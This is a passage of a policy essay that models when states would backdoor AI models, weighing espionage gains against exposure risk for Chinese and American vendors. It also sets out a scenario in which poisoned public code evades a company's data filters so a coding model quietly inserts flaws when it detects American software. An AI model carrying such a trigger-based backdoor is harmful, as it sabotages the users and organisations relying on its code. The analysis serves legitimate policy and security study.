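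Deterrence is stronger than these figures imply because open weights are permanent. People may use a model for only two years, but old copies stay in circulation, so the state would still risk exposure after the benefit ended. With r at 0.05, two years of benefit are worth about 26% as much as a benefit that lasts until exposure, so the threshold rises from $100 million to about $390 million a year. The true increase is probably smaller, because researchers lose interest in old models, customers may care less about a fault in one, and flawed code can stay in use long after people stop using the model that wrote it.

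The value of w also depends on who in the government decides. A trade ministry would worry about exports, while an intelligence agency gets credit for the secrets it collects and may never be held responsible for a software company's lost sales. When Crypto AG came under suspicion in the 1990s, German politicians wanted to leave the operation, and the BND's officers regretted it.

### Keeping a backdoor for a war

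A state could also leave a backdoor unused until it needed it for a single act, such as crippling an enemy's logistics software. Call the value of that act S, and suppose the state carries it out T years from now and gives the backdoor away by doing so. The plan is worth

e^(−(r+h)T) × (S − awL) − h × awL × (1 − e^(−(r+h)T)) / (r + h)

The first part is the value of the attack minus the loss it causes the vendor, discounted for the delay and for the chance that someone finds the backdoor first. If h is 0.1 and T is five years, that chance is about 39%. The second part is the expected loss from discovery during the delay. If r is 0.05 and the other illustrative values are unchanged, S has to exceed about $1.7 billion.

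War would raise S, because disabling an enemy's systems is worth far more during the fighting. It would also lower w, because the two countries would probably have stopped most of their trade already, leaving the vendor few customers to lose on the other side, and the state would care more about winning than about exports. If w fell from 0.2 to 0.02 when war broke out, S would have to exceed only about $840 million. Most of that amount would be needed to offset the risk of discovery during peacetime.

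However, the war may never come. If there were a 10% chance of it in year five and the backdoor would otherwise never be used, S would have to be about $13.5 billion, more than the White House's estimate of the damage from NotPetya. A planner who expected a major war might still accept that threshold. A state that had planted the backdoor for spying would not need such a large gain, because the spying would already have justified the risk.

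Open-weight models would be awkward to use as weapons, though. A state cannot send a command to a copy that runs offline, so the trigger would have to be something like a date or a phrase that the target was certain to enter. A date would trigger the sabotage everywhere at once, including in neutral countries whose goodwill the state would need during a war.

### What China has to lose

Beijing has made open models part of its industrial and foreign policy. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China reported in November 2026 that the State Council, China's cabinet, had ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". State investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power help sustain developers that are losing a lot of money. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress,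 describes China as having gone "all in". By March 2026, outside developers had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen.

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) traces this policy partly to a shortage of chips. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Open release lets developers around the world improve Chinese models and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to them. Sharma adds that eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their chips the day it came out. If foreign users abandoned these models, Chinese chipmakers would lose one of their better chances of competing with Nvidia.

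Exposure could also weaken China's diplomatic influence. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that receive free models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". Singapore's national AI programme has already built a model on Qwen. A proven backdoor would give such governments an obvious reason to choose other models.

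The companies' income from open models is also growing. Alibaba uses Qwen to bring customers to its cloud business. According to Sharma, AI revenue from that business helps to justify about $17 billion a year of new infrastructure. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement, and Moonshot's revenue has reportedly tripled since the release. Even users who pay nothing have to come back for the next version, which is the free-software equivalent of the repeat purchase on which Klein and Leffler's argument depends.

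Beijing may care about the damage more than the guilty company does. Klein and Leffler note that if buyers can't tell which firm made a product, one firm's bad goods reduce sales for the whole industry. Many foreign buyers already treat "Chinese AI" as one category, so a backdoor in a Moonshot model would probably hurt Alibaba and Zhipu as well. Unlike Moonshot, a government trying to build a national industry could not ignore those companies' losses. If the other companies together lost as much as Moonshot did, and Beijing fully counted both losses, w would in effect be 2 and the threshold would be $1 billion a year.

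A backdoor could also harm China's own users. According to Cheung and Wang, Chinese ministries, banks and military users want open weights because they can run them offline on classified data. If they used the same weights that foreigners download, a foreign intelligence service that discovered the trigger might use it against them, much as intruders took over the weakness in Juniper's devices. Beijing could give its own agencies a clean version, but then more people would have to know about the backdoor.

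### Why Beijing might discount the loss

Some of these benefits are vague. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, sums them up as "good vibes, exposure, and maybe still a path to revenue". He also notes that Xi's speech in July called for security and control as well as openness, and that Beijing could stop the releases. Beijing is reportedly interested in export controls on the best models, which suggests that it might willingly give up some foreign users. The models' makers would then have less to lose if a backdoor were exposed.

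Part of the reputational damage has already happened. The Cipher Brief (2024) argues that the 2017 National Intelligence Law drew attention to how ordinary Chinese companies might have to help spies, and provoked dozens of strong reactions abroad. This earlier damage lowers L, but existing bans also lower g by keeping the models away from the Pentagon and other valuable targets.

The private US market is still open to Chinese models, however. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the United States had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation and was relying on narrower measures, such as limits on government purchases. China therefore has much more to lose in AI than Huawei had in Britain after the ban on its 5G equipment.

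Beijing could also expect to deny everything, because a backdoor is hard to trace. In the illustrative example, lowering *a* from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the threshold from $100 million to $20 million a year.

### Could a Chinese company refuse?

China's National Intelligence Law is ambiguous about whether companies can refuse to help intelligence agencies. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, points out that Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to cooperate, and that Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand their help. He found no explicit right to refuse and no procedure for suspending an improper demand. Officials can punish people who "obstruct" intelligence work, but the law does not specify whether declining to help counts as obstruction. The drafters removed "enterprises" from the list of those who must assist but kept "organizations", which could still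 cover companies.

Huawei commissioned a legal opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, which concluded that Chinese law does not empower officials to demand backdoors and does not extend to Huawei's foreign subsidiaries. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, put these claims to other lawyers. Lester Ross, an American lawyer in Beijing, called the argument about backdoors "disingenuous" because it left out the broader duty to cooperate. Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, thought that a company that refused the state would suffer for it regardless of the law.

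Huawei also cited the London law firm Clifford Chance's review of the opinion. According to Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy*, the review included a warning not to treat it as a legal opinion on Chinese law. Jeremy Daum, an American specialist in Chinese law, gave a more sympathetic reading in 2024. He doubted that Article 7 was meant to make people gather information, and noted that it has no penalty of its own. But he too thought a direct request from the security services would be hard to resist.

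Yang found no public example of a company that had refused the Chinese authorities' requests for data, other than by leaving the country. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies that refused successfully would have good reason to keep quiet. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, goes further and writes that no Chinese company has "the legal basis or political space to refuse" the Party.

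Foreign governments have acted while the legal dispute continues. When Australia excluded Huawei from 5G in 2018, it cited vendors "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions", according to The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China’s intelligence and counter-espionage laws*. That wording covers orders with no basis in Chinese law.

### Paying the company, or going around it

Sabotage costs a state much less if it can force a company to help. A company bears the whole loss from exposure, so in the illustrative example it should want at least h·a·L, or $500 million a year, to help willingly. A state that had to pay this would go ahead only if the backdoor were worth more than $500 million, compared with $100 million if it could order the company to help.

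Companies may settle for much less than the calculation suggests. RSA reportedly accepted $10 million, perhaps because it did not understand what it was selling. A state can also offer favours that it can easily grant, such as licences, government contracts or access to scarce chips.

Managers sometimes take such a risk without any government asking them to. Banerjee and Aarne mention Volkswagen's emissions fraud when discussing executives who might corrupt their own company's models. Volkswagen programmed its diesel engines to recognise an official test and cut their emissions only then, which is a hidden behaviour with a trigger. It did this despite having a famous name and an enormous amount of future business to protect, and later agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle the American claims.

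Staff are another obstacle, because each person who knows about the backdoor could reveal it. Suppose outsiders have a 5% chance of exposing the backdoor each year, and each insider adds one percentage point. With five insiders, h is 0.1 and the threshold is $100 million, as before, but with 50, h rises to 0.55 and the threshold to $550 million. Leaks also make attribution much easier, since an insider can produce documents showing who gave the order.

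A state would therefore want to involve as few people as possible, and might recruit one or two engineers without telling the company. The managers' fear of ruin would then be irrelevant. Banerjee and Aarne think that data for the later stages of training probably gets less scrutiny than text from the public web, which would help an insider. But colleagues might notice the tampering, or later training might weaken it.

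### The United States and its vendors

The US government's record gives no reason to assume it would always be more restrained. It took part in five of the nine dated compromises and let Crypto AG and RSA bear most of the commercial risk. The main differences today are how well the companies can fight back and what they could lose.

American companies can challenge the government in court. Tanner notes that corporations and foundations have sued over intelligence requests and the accompanying gag orders. Yang mentions that Microsoft won an appeal against handing over data stored in Dublin, although Congress then passed a law requiring companies to provide data held abroad. Vendors can also complain in public, as Cisco's chief executive did to President Obama. Lawsuits and lobbying raise w because officials who ignore a vendor's losses may have to defend themselves.

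The government has nevertheless gained new leverage over AI companies. In July 2026 CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate who may use the newest American models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes an unpublished federal framework for AI models as a de facto licensing system. Nothing public suggests that officials have used either power to request a backdoor, but a company that needs the government's approval for its next product would find it harder to refuse such a request.

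If exposure would cost an American vendor $50 billion and free media and courts raised a to 0.8, the threshold would be $800 million a year, with w and h as before. That would deter an agency more than in the Chinese example, but not enough to protect a target it valued in the billions. The most capable American models also stay on their makers' servers, so outsiders can't keep a copy and search it for ten years. That might make h much lower than for an open-weight model, which would weaken deterrence.

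### Easier ways to spy

The value g includes only what a backdoor adds to the state's other options. If a backdoor would yield intelligence worth $500 million a year and ordinary hacking could yield $450 million of that at the same cost, g is $50 million. In the illustrative case, the risk of exposure would then be enough to deter the state from planting the backdoor.

| Method | What the state gets | Main drawback | Who loses customers if it comes out |
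|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in its own country's open-weight model | Influence over the output wherever the model runs, even offline | Permanent evidence in a public file | Its own vendor |
| Ordinary hacking | Access to chosen networks | Separate work on each target | Often the hacked company |
| Data from hosted services | Users' prompts, files and activity | Cautious targets avoid foreign servers | Its own vendor |
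| Poisoning a rival country's model | Influence over the output of a model its targets trust | Little control over the result | The rival |

AI is making ordinary hacking easier. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted what it believed was the first largely autonomous AI espionage campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Discovery of Autonomous AI Espionage Raises Legal and Regulatory Questions*, 2025). The House committees cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks on software flaws by itself. An agency with such tools can exploit programmers' accidental mistakes, so it has less need to plant new flaws. But the same tools also help defenders find and repair flaws, which would make a reliable supply of new ones more valuable.

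A state could also collect data through a hosted service, which would leave no incriminating file in public hands. In February 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi Claw, an AI agent that runs continuously on the company's servers and can connect to a user's computer. *Kimi Claw*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warns that Chinese law could apply to the data. Moonshot's privacy policy names a Singapore company as the provider, never mentions China, and allows the company to share user information with affiliates. But the state could collect data only from people willing to give a Chinese service access to their files, which should exclude most defence ministries.

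### Poisoning a rival's model

The argument that sabotage is too risky reverses when a state corrupts somebody else's model. Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the same institute, imagine this happening in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. In their scenario, Chinese operatives have spent years breaking into systems one at a time, with results that are "impressive but inefficient". They steal credentials from engineers at a leading American AI company, learn how it filters its training data, and fill public code repositories with poisoned examples designed to pass the filters.

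The company's next coding model adds subtle flaws when it recognises signs of American software, such as naming styles that federal contractors use. The company's researchers discover the problem nine months after the attack, and by then nobody can tell which recent code is safe. American businesses and agencies have to rewrite years of software, and Chinese AI and software companies gain market share worldwide.

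In this scenario, the company with a reputation to lose is the victim, so its fear of exposure does nothing to restrain the attackers. The state's calculation changes accordingly. Let M be the new business its own companies win if nobody traces the attack, and D the cost to the state of sanctions and retaliation if somebody does. Exposure deters the state only if

g < h × (a × D − (1 − a) × w × M)

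If a is 0.3, w is 0.2 and M is $10 billion, again only for illustration, D has to exceed about $4.7 billion for exposure to hurt the state on balance. Below that, the state would expect to benefit from exposure as well as from the backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne don't say whether anyone in their scenario proves that China was responsible. The result depends heavily on that, because customers who learned that Chinese spies had sabotaged an American model would be unlikely to buy a Chinese one.

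Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers and that the risk of being identified is one of the main constraints on them, because a state that is caught faces diplomatic damage and possible sanctions. Employees who take part risk prison. Terrorist groups might try crude poisoning but are less likely to succeed, and ordinary criminals can make money more easily from ransomware.

Poisoning is also unreliable. An outsider who plants text on the public web can't be sure that the company will collect it, the filters will miss it or the model will learn the intended behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray". An insider with access to the later stages of training could be much more precise. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), an American government agency, warned that Chinese laws may compel Chinese citizens who work for American companies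 in China to assist intelligence services. But a recruited insider is also a potential witness whom American prosecutors may be able to question.

Past responses to state hacking suggest that D can be fairly low. The American sanctions and expulsions after the SolarWinds attack probably cost Russia far less than $4.7 billion. But that operation was mostly espionage. A poisoned model that led to attacks on banks and military systems would provoke a much harsher response, so a state might use one to spy but hesitate to use it for destruction.
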